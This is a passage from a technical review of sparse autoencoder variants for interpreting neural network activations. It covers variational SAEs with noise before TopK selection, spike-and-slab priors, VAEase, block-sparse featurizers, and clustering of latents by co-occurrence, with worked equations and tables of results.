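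### Why noise was supposed to help

Baker and colleagues reasoned that sampling turns each latent from a point along its decoder direction into a blurred region. They expected latents with overlapping regions to interfere with each other, and training to push them apart. They found no sign of this separation. With k = 512, the decoder directions were about equally similar to one another in the vSAE and the TopK SAE. With k = 64, they were slightly more similar in the vSAE, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0058, compared with 0.0001 in the TopK SAE.

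The revised paper tests a more precise hypothesis about how much information a latent can carry. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) had already described the latents of a variational autoencoder as separate noisy channels. The network can send more through a channel only by spreading out the means or by shrinking the noise, and the KL term penalises both. For a Gaussian channel, the limit is

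½ log(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) nats

where Var(μ) is the variance of the latent's mean across tokens, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. If Var(μ) is 3 and σ² is 1, the limit is ½ ln 4, or 0.69 nats. This is exactly one bit, enough for the answer to one yes-or-no question per token. Reducing σ² to 0.05 raises the limit to about 2.1 nats. A real latent would carry less than the limit, because reaching it requires means that themselves follow a Gaussian distribution, whereas the means of a sparse latent are mostly zero.

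Baker and Li hypothesised that this limit would favour general latents. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for American legal citations and another for British ones. If noise obscures the small difference between them, a single latent for legal citations would do nearly as well. Near-duplicates would then merge, freeing space in the dictionary for other features. This argument requires that the noise is actually present and that it mainly blurs the values of active latents. In Baker and Li's experiments, the first condition fails when the variance is fixed, and the second fails when it is learned.

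### With fixed variance, the KL term is an L2 penalty

If σ is 1 for every latent, the last three parts of the KL term cancel, because 1 − 1 − ln 1 = 0. This leaves

KL = ½ Σᵢ μᵢ² = ½‖μ‖²

which is an L2 penalty, a penalty on the sum of the squared latents. Baker and Li's released code also skips the sampling step when the variance is fixed and passes μ straight to TopK. The whole model is then a TopK SAE with the loss

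‖x − x̂‖² + (β/2)‖μ‖²

The earlier post describes latents sampled with a variance of 1. If its results came from the released code, they show the effect of an L2 penalty without sampling noise.

Unlike the L1 penalty, an L2 penalty shrinks small latents without setting them to zero. In the earlier one-latent example, it divides the projection by 1 + β/2. With β = 1, a projection of 3 gives 2, as it did under the L1 penalty, but a projection of 0.8 gives 0.53 instead of 0.

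To check the equivalence in practice, Baker and Li compared the fixed-variance vSAE with a separately written TopK SAE that has an L2 penalty, training each from 13 random seeds. For each comparison, they took the difference between the two groups' averages, then repeatedly reassigned the 26 runs to the groups at random to see how often chance produced a difference as large. Because 26 runs can be divided into two groups of 13 in about 10.4 million ways, this test can detect very small differences if the runs within each group agree closely.

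The two models should have matched, but at first they did not. Baker and Li traced the whole gap to five details of the implementation:

- whether the encoder subtracts a bias from x first
- whether the penalty starts at full strength or builds up over the first 1,000 steps
- whether the decoder directions start with length 0.1 or length 1
- whether training removes the part of each gradient that would change a decoder direction's length
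- whether the initial weights come from a uniform or a Gaussian distribution

They then matched these details cumulatively. The table gives the remaining difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the spread across runs. A positive number means the vSAE scored lower. "Performance recovered" is how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. The last two columns are for the share of latents that hardly ever fire, first at a stricter threshold and then at a looser one.

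| Details matched so far | FVE | Performance recovered | Rarely firing, strict | Rarely firing, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and penalty build-up | −5.7 | −8.5 | −2.8 | +13.0 |
| + initial decoder length | +16.5 | +17.7 | +0.8 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) |
| + gradient adjustment | +3.8 | +4.9 | −2.4 | −3.7 |
| + initial weights | −0.3 (n.s.) | −0.8 (n.s.) | −0.1 (n.s.) | −0.6 (n.s.) |

With all five details matched, no difference is statistically significant. The remaining gap in the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.0003. Baker and Li point out that failing to find a difference does not prove equivalence, but here the algebra shows that the two objectives are the same.

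The values of d are huge because runs of the same model differ so little. In absolute terms, the intermediate FVE gaps were on the order of hundredths, which is about the size of the improvements that papers on new SAE designs often report. Matching the initial decoder length removed the difference in rarely firing latents but widened the FVE gap, so stopping the comparison there would have suggested that the "variational" design has a large effect when it has none.

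The gradient adjustment made no detectable difference in a TopK SAE without a penalty, but it clearly mattered in one with a penalty. A likely reason is that longer decoder directions allow smaller latents, which lowers the penalty. With a penalty, the gradient therefore tends to lengthen the directions, and the adjustment removes that tendency.

### Why an L2 penalty does not favour general latents

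When the variance is fixed, there is no noise to limit capacity, so any preference for general latents would have to come from the L2 penalty. Baker and Li show that its preference runs the other way. Suppose that an activation vector has a component of size c along some direction. If one latent represents it, the penalty is proportional to c². If two latents with that same decoder direction share it equally, the penalty is proportional to

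2 × (c/2)² = c²/2

The reconstruction is the same in both cases, so the smaller penalty with the duplicate lowers the total loss. An L1 penalty would be the same with or without the duplicate, since c/2 + c/2 = c. TopK discourages duplication because the second latent takes up one of the k places. It is unclear which effect is stronger in a trained model.

Two latents that share a direction in this way would fire together and have nearly identical decoder directions, so clustering by either co-occurrence or direction would group them. Because the group would exist only as a result of the penalty, it would not be evidence about the network or the text.

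The results also undermine the earlier explanation for the vSAE's poor performance. In their post, Baker and colleagues observed that many of the vSAE's latents never fired. They attributed this to the KL term pushing latents towards zero, and thought that losing these latents had damaged reconstruction. But among nine fixed-variance versions in the revised paper, those with better reconstruction had more latents that rarely fired, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.78 at the two thresholds. Baker and Li call this analysis exploratory, and a latent that rarely fires is not the same as a dead one. Still, the correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that inactive latents caused the poor reconstruction. The fixed penalty also did little harm overall. In six pilot runs with β = 1, the vSAE's average FVE was 0.889, compared with 0.900 for the plain TopK SAE.

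### With learned variance, noise changes which latents are on

Reconstruction collapses once the vSAE learns its own variances and samples from them. FVE is 0.329 at β = 10⁻⁴, the smallest nonzero weight Baker and Li tried, and falls to zero by β = 10⁻².

Baker and Li attribute 96.1 per cent of the loss in FVE to sampling. Removing the KL term raises FVE only to 0.351, which recovers 0.022 of the 0.571 lost, or the remaining 3.9 per cent.

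To explain the damage, they measured the gap between the smallest latent value that TopK keeps and the largest that it drops. In a trained TopK SAE without noise, the median gap is 0.0001, and the gap is below 0.0006 on 99 per cent of tokens. The code keeps σ at or above about 0.05, which is 80 to 540 times these gaps.

This comparison shows only that noise will change the selection near the cut, which might not matter much, because swapping the 256th-largest latent for the 257th is a minor change when their values are almost the same. Baker and Li also measured a more serious effect. They ran one trained vSAE, whose σ started at 0.22, twice on the same tokens and selected 256 latents each time. The two selections had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.109, compared with 0.067 for random selections. The two passes therefore shared about 50 of the 256 latents, compared with 32 by chance (assuming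 2,048 latents, the dictionary size that this chance level implies). Even the latents with the largest means often dropped out.

On average, 71 per cent of the selected latents were not among the 256 with the largest means, and 24 per cent had a mean of zero, so noise alone turned them on. This can happen because the selection is made from so many latents. If 1,000 latents have a mean of zero and σ is 0.22, about 23 will have sampled values above 0.44, enough to displace many latents that represent something in the input.

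Co-occurrence counts from such a model would be of little use for clustering, because many of them would be the result of random sampling. If a latent that is on in one pass has only a 20 per cent chance of being on in the next, and latents drop out independently, two latents that fire together have roughly a 4 per cent chance of doing so again on the same token.

### What happens as the noise shrinks

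Baker and Li then varied the starting value of σ over a twelvefold range. They also tried BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The table gives the results for TopK and JumpReLU.

| Starting σ | TopK: FVE | TopK: Jaccard | JumpReLU: L0 | JumpReLU: FVE | JumpReLU: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.263 |
| 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 203 | 0.467 | 0.320 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
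| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 268 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 269 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.709 |
| No noise | 0.900 | 1 | 270 | 0.921 | 1 |

For TopK, reconstruction and the stability of the selection always improve as noise decreases, and their correlation across the six noise levels is 0.95. BatchTopK follows the same pattern but does slightly worse. At the lowest noise level, it keeps 80.9 per cent of its noise-free FVE, compared with 83.2 per cent for TopK.

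Part of the 0.571 gap is a failure of optimisation that a better starting point avoids. The network learns its variances, so it can reduce harmful noise during training, and removing the KL term removes a penalty for doing so. The run without a KL term still ended at 0.351, while runs that started with less noise reached 0.749, so training evidently did not find the better solution. At the lowest noise level the code allows, TopK still loses 0.151.

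Baker and Li conclude that reconstruction suffers because the noise scrambles the selection. Noise does scramble the selection, but it also corrupts the values of the latents that stay on. Both effects grow with σ, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the scrambling. In the three noisiest TopK runs, FVE nearly doubles from 0.252 to 0.471 while the selection stays close to random, which suggests that the corrupted values matter. A model that selected latents by their means and added noise only to their values would separate the two effects.

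### JumpReLU fails differently

JumpReLU selects latents by learned thresholds, so Baker and Li's version adds a penalty whenever L0 differs from a target of 256. As in the other designs, the noise comes before the on/off decision.

High noise made JumpReLU miss its sparsity target. At the two highest noise levels, L0 dropped to 122 and 203. Baker and Li explain that the noise pushed latents below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At the third-highest level, L0 was about 30 per cent above the target. TopK cannot miss its target because it always selects exactly k latents.

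A model with 122 active latents reconstructs worse than one with 270, whichever latents it selects, so Baker and Li looked separately at the seven noise levels where L0 was between 240 and 320. They had added four of these after seeing L0 change in the first runs. Across the seven, Jaccard similarity barely changed, from 0.708 to 0.724, while FVE rose from 0.679 to 0.785 as the noise fell. The correlation between Jaccard similarity and FVE was −0.55, compared with +0.96 across all ten noise levels.

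The negative correlation means little because it comes from seven points with almost no variation in Jaccard. It is more useful to know that FVE changed by a tenth while the selection remained about equally stable. Missing the sparsity target does not explain the lower FVE either. At the lowest noise level, L0 was 270, the same as without noise, but FVE was 0.785 compared with 0.921. Some of this loss could come from the roughly one in six latents that still differ between passes, but noise on the values of active latents probably causes much of it. If so, the same noise would also have hurt the TopK models.

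### Two benchmarks that disagree

In an appendix, Baker and Li compare one fixed-variance vSAE with one TopK SAE on two interpretability benchmarks, and each SAE scores better on one of them. Both SAEs have 8,192 latents and use activations from Pythia-70M, another small language model. The first benchmark, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as gender when it should detect profession. It measures how much of this bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents most associated with the cue. The second, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), measures whether switching off the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.

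Only 1,474 of the vSAE's latents were live, and having fewer latents makes this kind of selective removal easier. For a fairer comparison, Baker and Li restricted the TopK SAE to its 1,474 most frequently used latents. The vSAE then scored higher on SCR (0.102 against 0.020) but lower on TPP (0.106 against 0.191).

Neither score is good evidence of how well the latents are organised. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested both benchmarks on synthetic data with known features. At their usual settings, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP had almost no correlation with how closely the decoder directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends using neither. Baker and Li's two SAEs also differ in more than the KL term, because only the TopK SAE used an auxiliary loss that helps prevent dead latents.

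### How far the negative result extends

Outside the appendix, all of Baker and Li's models come from one small language model, at one layer, with one dictionary size and one value of k. The value of k may matter most. With 256 of about 2,048 latents on, one latent in eight is active on each token, compared with 32 of 12,288 in one of the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained. With so many active, the TopK cutoff falls among small, closely spaced values. In a sparser SAE it would fall higher up, where the gaps are probably wider, and the same noise might change fewer selections. Lowering the limit on σ would also help, since a vSAE with almost no noise behaves like an ordinary TopK SAE, but the model would lose the capacity limit that motivated the design.

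The experiments are good evidence against adding Gaussian noise before a TopK selection, at least at the noise levels tested. They are less conclusive about the capacity argument, because the noise disrupted the selection before it could limit the values of a stable set of latents. For learned variance, Baker and Li argue against the capacity argument using reconstruction and selection stability, which do not directly measure how general the latents are. The argument could still hold in a model that keeps the selection stable.

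These results do not rule out random latents in general. Baker and Li suggest placing the noise in the on/off decision, or using a prior that gives positive probability to exactly zero. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a variational autoencoder that can prune unneeded latent dimensions by a different mechanism than ordinary SAEs use.

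## Models with an explicit probability that a latent or a group is off

Baker and Li's variational SAE added noise before selecting which latents were on, so the noise disrupted the selection. An alternative is to give each latent's on/off decision its own random variable and model the latent's strength separately. One such variable can also control a group of latents, which builds into the prior the assumption that some latents belong together.

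### Why a density never produces a zero

Under a Gaussian or exponential prior, a latent has no chance of being exactly zero. With an exponential prior of rate 2, for example, it falls between 0 and 0.001 only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, point out that sparse coding therefore has no sparsity in its prior and gets zeros only from the MAP estimate.

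The exponential also has just one parameter to set both how often a latent is near zero and how large it gets. For a latent to stay below 0.1 on 99 per cent of tokens, the rate must be about 46, and the chance of a value above 1 is then one in 10²⁰. An exponential prior therefore cannot describe a latent that is rarely on but large when it is on, such as one for legal citations in a general corpus.

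### The spike-and-slab model

A spike-and-slab prior generates each latent in two steps:

1. Draw h, which is 1 (on) with probability π and 0 (off) otherwise.
2. If h is 1, draw a strength s from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance τ².

The latent is a = hs, and the activation vector is x = Wa + ε as before. π controls how often the latent is on, and μ and τ² control its strength when it is on. Unlike in most SAEs, this strength can be negative.

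For a single latent whose decoder direction has length one, everything relevant in x is its projection p onto that direction. If the latent is off, p is pure noise with variance σ². If it is on, p has mean μ and variance σ² + τ². Bayes' rule gives

P(on | p) = πN(p; μ, σ² + τ²) / [πN(p; μ, σ² + τ²) + (1 − π)N(p; 0, σ²)]

where N(p; m, v) is the Gaussian density at p with mean m and variance v. The table uses π = 0.05, μ = 2 and τ² = σ² = 0.5, and compares the result with the L1 estimate from the earlier one-latent example (λ = 2).

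| Projection | Probability of "on" | Expected strength if on | L1 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 2.5 | 2 |

The L1 estimate for a projection of 1.5 is a weak activation. Under the spike-and-slab model, the latent is probably off, but if it is on, it is fairly strong. The model also pulls the strength towards its usual value of 2 instead of towards zero, so it avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

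### Inference and explaining away

Goodfellow and colleagues trace this prior to Mitchell and Beauchamp (1988), and several groups had already combined it with sparse coding. Goodfellow and colleagues contributed an inference method fast enough for thousands of latents. Exact inference has to consider every combination of on and off latents, and 1,600 latents have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations. Their method instead approximates the posterior by treating the latents as independent of one another given x, while keeping the dependence between each latent's on/off variable and its strength.

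The method updates all the latents repeatedly, perhaps 20 times per input. For one latent, let r be the projection onto its decoder direction of whatever the other latents leave unexplained, and let s be its current estimated strength. With decoder directions of length one, the new log odds that it is on are

log(π / (1 − π)) + (rs − s²/2)/σ² − (s − μ)²/2τ² − ½ log(1 + τ²/σ²)

The first term measures how common the latent is, and the second measures how much it would reduce the reconstruction error. The third penalises an unusual strength, and the last corrects for the uncertainty in s. With no other latents and a projection of 3, s is 2.5 and the log odds are 5.2, which gives the probability of 0.995 in the table.

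Latents compete through r, which causes explaining away when their decoder directions overlap. Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, both latents have the parameters above, and x is exactly 3 times the first direction. The projections are then 3 and 2.7. If each latent were the only one in the model, the first would be on with probability 99.5 per cent and the second with probability 97.7 per cent. With both in the model, an exact calculation over the four on/off combinations gives 81 per cent for the first, 21 per cent for the second, and only 2.6 per cent for both being on together. If the latents were independent given x, the last figure would be 17 per cent.

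The approximation exaggerates the result. If the updates start with the first latent on, they settle at a probability of about 99 per cent for the first latent and 1.4 per cent for the second. An approximation with independent latents cannot represent "one or the other, but not both", so here it puts nearly all the probability on one. Co-occurrence counts based on it would not reflect the uncertainty about which latent is responsible.

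*Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio, 2012), an earlier version of the work, shows this competition on image patches. The data first turn many latents on, and later updates turn most of them off. In a trained model with 1,600 latents, the probability that a latent was on ended below 1 per cent in 91.8 per cent of cases. The paper contrasts this with a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of model that computes each latent independently given the input, so latents with similar directions have similar activations. A ReLU SAE also computes its latents separately, so similar latents may fire together where full inference would keep only some of them on.

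The practical gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a classifier using spike-and-slab latents reached 78.3 per cent accuracy and one using sparse coding reached 78.8. The difference was within the margin of error. The spike-and-slab method did, however, win a 2011 competition on learning from few labelled examples, with 48.6 per cent accuracy on 100 classes. These results do not show whether the latents match a network's own features. The prior treats the on/off variables as independent, so the model has no groups.

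### VAEase: a gate computed from the noise

A binary variable is hard to train by gradient descent because it jumps from 0 to 1. A relaxed gate avoids the jump by multiplying the latent by a number anywhere between 0 and 1. Lu, Zhu and colleagues add such a gate to a variational autoencoder in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* and call the result VAEase.

An ordinary variational autoencoder turns a latent off by giving it mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes its KL term zero. The decoder then receives pure noise from that latent. A linear decoder can block the noise only by setting the latent's decoder direction to zero, and that turns the latent off for every input. VAEase instead multiplies each sampled latent z by one minus its standard deviation:

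z̃ = (1 − σ)z

An off latent with σ = 0.98 and a sampled value of 1.3 passes 0.026 to the decoder, while an on latent with σ = 0.05 and a sampled value of 2 passes 1.9. The same latent can be on for one input and off for another. VAEase has no TopK step, so noise in an off latent cannot displace a latent that is on.

The KL term then works much like a penalty for each active latent. For a latent with mean 0, it is 0 nats at σ = 1 and about 2.5 nats at σ = 0.05. But VAEase has no explicit probability that a latent is off. Its prior is still a standard Gaussian, and its gate approaches zero without reaching it. Lu and colleagues count active latents by choosing the threshold that best separates the values of σ into two groups.

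The main theorem about VAEase covers data that lie on several low-dimensional surfaces, or manifolds, and requires at least as many latents as the manifolds' dimensions added together. As the decoder's noise variance goes to zero, the best possible solution reconstructs the data almost perfectly, and for nearly every point the number of active latents equals the dimension of that point's manifold. An ordinary variational autoencoder cannot always achieve this. A second theorem shows that, for a simplified decoder and a single data point, the VAEase loss has one minimum (ignoring changes of sign), while an SAE's loss can have 2ᵈ minima in d dimensions.

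The condition on the number of latents is hard to meet in the setting where researchers usually train SAEs. If a network has 1,000 one-dimensional features with 10 present at a time, each combination of 10 spans its own ten-dimensional space. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, far more than any dictionary could cover in this way. The theorem therefore suits data in which each point belongs to one of a few manifolds better than it suits activations that are sums of many features. It also guarantees the right number of active latents but does not guarantee that each one has a meaning.

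On synthetic data that meet the condition, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents for three 4-dimensional subspaces, close to the true dimension. The ordinary variational autoencoder used 13 for each. A TopK SAE with k = 4 used 10, 10 and 7, because different points on the same subspace activated different latents.

Lu and colleagues also tested VAEase on language-model activations, using about 2.1 million vectors of 512 dimensions from a Pythia model:

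| Model | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| SAE with log penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 |

VAEase has both the lowest error and the fewest active latents. But all the models had only 300 latents, fewer than the 512 dimensions of the activations, whereas SAEs for interpretability usually have many more latents than dimensions. The TopK SAE was tested with only one value of k. VAEase also computes its gate with an extra layer that the SAEs lack, and some of the improvement may come from this more flexible encoder. Lu and colleagues did not try to interpret the latents, so the experiment doesn't show whether they are easier to interpret than an SAE's.

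An analysis in the paper's appendix that bears on groups compared pairs of images and counted the latents active for one image but not the other. For pictures of clothing, the average count was 0.68 within a class and 2.11 between classes, although the model was trained without class labels. For handwritten digits, the counts were 0.31 and 0.49, with about 16 latents active per image. Nearly the same latents were active for every digit, so being able to vary the set of active latents mattered little there.

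### One on/off variable for a block

We can make several latents switch on together by giving them a shared on/off variable. We divide the latents into blocks of b and let a_g be the list of latents in block g. The latents in a block are all zero when the block is off, and each can take any value when it is on. One reason to do this is that some properties, such as the orientation of a curve, seem to vary within a small region of activation space that no single direction covers.

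The group penalty, known as the group lasso, replaces the sum of the latents with the sum of the blocks' lengths. Its derivation follows that of the L1 penalty. Let each block have a prior density proportional to exp(−β‖a_g‖), where ‖a_g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared latents. The MAP estimate then minimises

‖x − Wa‖² + λ Σ_g ‖a_g‖, with λ = 2σ²β

For blocks of one latent, the group penalty is the same as the L1 penalty. For a block of two, the latents (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, so the group penalty is 5 for both, while the L1 penalty is 5 for the first and 7 for the second. If a block at (4, 0) moves to (4, 0.1), the L1 penalty grows by 0.1 but the group penalty grows by only about 0.001. Once one latent in a block is on, turning on the others therefore adds very little to the group penalty.

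When the two decoder directions are perpendicular and of length one, and λ = 2, the L1 penalty produces its estimate by moving each projection towards zero by 1. The group penalty shortens the whole block by 1 without changing its direction, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than 1.

| Projections | L1 estimate | Group estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (2, 3) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| (3, 0.5) | (2, 0) | (2.01, 0.34) |
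| (0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| (0.6, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Under the group penalty, a weak latent stays nonzero when its group contains a strong one. But the corresponding prior is still a density, so exact zeros again come only from the MAP estimate.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use a true spike-and-slab prior on each block. A block is off with probability 1 − π, and otherwise its latents are uniformly distributed in a ball of radius R. They show that the MAP estimate minimises

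½‖x − Wa‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π), where V is the volume of the ball. With π = 0.05, σ² = 0.5 and R = 5, a block of three latents costs 4.6. Three separate latents with the same settings would cost 2.6 each, or 7.9 together.

This prior only partly matches a sum of manifolds, as they say it does, because a property that varies around a circle would put the latents on a ring rather than evenly throughout a disc. The penalty also depends on the units, as in Girrbach and Akata's treatment of TopK. If we rescale the activations so that R is 0.05 and σ shrinks in proportion, the volume falls a million-fold and λ becomes negative, which rewards turning blocks on. The probability of "on" in the one-latent example does not depend on the units, because it compares two densities for the same projection.

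### Block-sparse featurizers

None of the three models that Fel and colleagues train computes a probability that a block is off. The prior motivates their design, but like ordinary SAEs they encode x in one pass. They call them block-sparse featurizers:

- The **vanilla** version has a free encoder and keeps the k blocks of greatest length.
- The **Grassmannian** version also keeps the k longest blocks, but the directions within a block must be perpendicular and of length one, and the encoder reuses the decoder's directions.
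- The **group lasso** version shortens each block by a learned threshold and adds the group penalty to the loss.

Latents can be negative in all three models, since a ReLU would confine each block to the region of its space where no coordinate is negative. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes selection as sparse across concepts but dense within each one. The researcher fixes the number and size of the blocks before training, and training determines the directions each block contains.

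Fel and colleagues first tested the featurizers on synthetic data with 128 known factors, half of them single directions and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres. Each data point was the sum of four factors. They matched each factor to one block and measured how much of the factor's variance that block reproduced. The featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored 0.53. Two other methods with multi-dimensional units, SMixAE and MFA (a mixture of factor analysers), scored 0.71 and 0.38 respectively. MFA did badly because it assigns each point to a single region and so cannot represent a sum of factors. The VAEase theorem is also hard to apply to data of this kind.

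The synthetic data have the structure that the featurizers assume, so their good score is unsurprising. For the SAE, Fel and colleagues counted only as many latents as the factor has dimensions. If an SAE covered a circle with twelve latents, the score would count only two of them, even if the twelve together reconstructed the circle well. The SAE's low score therefore shows that it spread the factor across more latents than were counted, not that it lost the information. Grouping those latents after training might recover the factor, but Fel and colleagues did not include that baseline.

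The experiment on real activations measured how many bits it takes to transmit an activation vector from the vision model DINOv3 at a given accuracy. The total includes the bits for identifying which blocks are on, the values in those blocks, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three latents, identifying the same 24 latents individually out of 12,288 would take about 247 bits.

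At the accuracy required for classifying images, the Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four latents, and the vanilla version with blocks of one to three, so in some settings single directions did as well as larger blocks. Fel and colleagues caution that the differences near the best size are small. When they allowed blocks of up to 16 latents, the average block effectively used about three dimensions. This suggests that the preferred size is not simply the largest available, though the figure is an average for one vision model.

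Individual blocks give more direct evidence of structure in the network. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, single neurons and SAE latents each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, but one block stayed active for all orientations and traced a closed loop as the curve turned. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found a block whose length followed the brightness of the lighting across twelve computer-generated objects. They selected this block by ranking all the blocks by how well they tracked the lighting, so the result shows that such a block exists but not how typical it is.

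Their results on downstream tasks are more mixed. Blocks detected ImageNet classes better than single SAE latents did, but Fel and colleagues used class labels to fit a direction inside each block, which is not possible with a single latent. Classifiers trained on all the block activations beat those trained on the raw activations at image recognition, but not at segmentation or depth estimation.

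### What a block assumes

All of these tests use vision models, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor fit if applied directly to language. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a related design, which Fel and colleagues describe as a theoretical treatment for language models. Like theirs, it keeps the longest blocks, but it adds a penalty that discourages a block from using more dimensions than it needs, so the researcher only has to set a maximum size. According to its theory, a sufficiently wide block can hold a whole feature, and training with unlimited data would recover the feature's subspace if it reached the best solution.

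In both designs, a latent can belong to only one block. A direction for "Washington" could belong with American presidents or with capital cities, but a block model must either place it in one block or learn it twice. The blocks are also independent in Fel and colleagues' prior, so it does not model which blocks tend to occur together.

Members of a block fire together by design, so their co-occurrence is not evidence about the text or the network. The way training groups directions into blocks can be evidence, but it has more than one possible cause. If legal citations and court names often appear together, putting them in one block takes up one of the k places instead of two whenever both are present. The block would then reflect the text, even if the network represents the two separately. This effect could not appear in the synthetic tests, because the four factors in each data point were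 chosen at random.

Overlapping groups would relax the restriction to one block. Fel and colleagues point to older work in statistics on overlapping and hierarchical groups, but do not build a featurizer with them. The idea can be illustrated with a latent g for animals and a latent s for horses. Penalise

√(g² + s²) + |s|

If both are zero, raising either one immediately increases the penalty. But if s is 2, raising g from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.0025, so the general latent will tend to be on whenever the specific one is. The specific latent need not be on whenever the general one is, because s is also penalized separately. This penalty could capture the one-sided relation that Jaccard and phi don't, but someone would have to decide before training which latent is the general one.

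## Clustering latents by how often they fire together

A block-sparse featurizer needs the number and size of its groups fixed before training. An alternative is to train an SAE first, then count which latents fire on the same tokens and look for groups in the counts. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*. They found that most latents belong to no group, but a small fraction form clusters, and some latents in these clusters are easy to misinterpret when examined individually.

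### From counts to clusters

For GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, including seven for layer 8 that range from 768 to 49,152 latents. For Gemma-2-2b they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run text through the language model and the SAE, and record which latents are active on each token. For GPT-2, a latent counts as active only above 1.5, which removes the weak activations that ReLU lets through.
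2. For every pair of latents, count the tokens on which both are active.
3. Convert each count to a Jaccard similarity, so that very frequent latents don't dominate.
4. Build a graph in which each latent is a node and each edge has the pair's Jaccard similarity as its weight. Remove the weakest edges, and search for a cutoff at which the largest connected piece has at most 200 latents.
5. Treat each remaining piece of two or more latents as a cluster. Collect text that activates it, and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations of its latents.

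For a cluster of five latents, each token has a list of five activations. PCA finds the directions along which these lists vary most, and the first two or three directions are enough for a plot.

A piece is connected if a path of edges links every pair of its members. Two latents can therefore share a cluster without ever firing together, as long as each fires often enough with a third.

The researcher chooses both the activation threshold and the limit of 200, and the limit can cause problems when many latents fire on the same token. In Gemma-2-2b, a special token marks the start of every text, and latents that fire only on that token have a Jaccard similarity of 1 with each other. If there were more than 200 such latents, no cutoff below 1 would separate them. Clarke and colleagues found that strong co-occurrence on this token pushed the cutoff very high, so they left special tokens out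 of the Gemma counts. The GPT-2 SAEs did not have this problem because their training data excluded the token.

### Chance, and the width of the SAE

Clarke and colleagues compared how often each pair of latents fired together with p(i)p(j), the rate expected if the two fired independently. The observed rates were more spread out than the expected ones. Many pairs fired together less often than expected. Some fired together more often, and these became less common as the SAEs grew wider.

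In wide SAEs, pairs that fire together less often than chance are weak evidence of anything. In GPT-2, the number of active latents per token levels off at about 30 as width increases. With 30 of 49,152 latents active, the average pair would share only 0.7 tokens by chance in a sample of 2 million, about the size of one sample Clarke and colleagues used. Real counts are whole numbers, so many independent pairs would share no tokens and fall below their expected count. A single shared token could also put a pair of rare latents far above chance. Counts from narrow SAEs are more reliable, because even with ten latents active per token, an average pair in the 768-latent SAE would share about 300 tokens by chance.

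The average rate of co-occurrence also fell steadily with width, but the growing number of pairs would cause a fall anyway. If the dictionary doubles while the number of active latents stays the same, the same number of co-occurrences is spread over about four times as many pairs.

Clusters became smaller in wider SAEs, and a smaller fraction of latents belonged to one, though the fraction eventually levelled off. Clarke and colleagues suggest that narrow SAEs have to combine general latents, such as "red" and "circle", while a wide SAE has room for a single latent for red circles. This is plausible, but the limit of 200 latents per cluster complicates the comparison. It allows a cluster to contain 26 per cent of the latents in the narrowest SAE but only 0.4 per cent in the widest. A wide SAE probably needs a stricter cutoff to stay within the limit, and a stricter cutoff breaks up clusters.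 Using the same cutoff at every width would show how much clusters still shrink.

### The hub of the weekday cluster

One cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 has eight latents. Seven of them each fire on a different day of the week. The eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday, because "Tuesday" dominates the text that activates it most.

Its role becomes clear only alongside the others. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front. On the token with the space, the Monday latent fires by itself. On the token without the space, the Monday latent and the eighth latent fire about equally strongly, and the same goes for the other days. The eighth latent therefore marks a missing space. Clarke and colleagues call it the hub and the other seven the spokes. (The PCA plot also arranges the days in a ring, which raises the separate question of whether they form one multi-dimensional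 feature.)

The hub is also what holds the cluster together. Suppose each day's latent fires on 100 tokens, 30 of them without a space, and the hub fires on all 210 tokens without a space. The Jaccard similarity of the hub and any spoke is then

30 / (100 + 210 − 30) = 0.11

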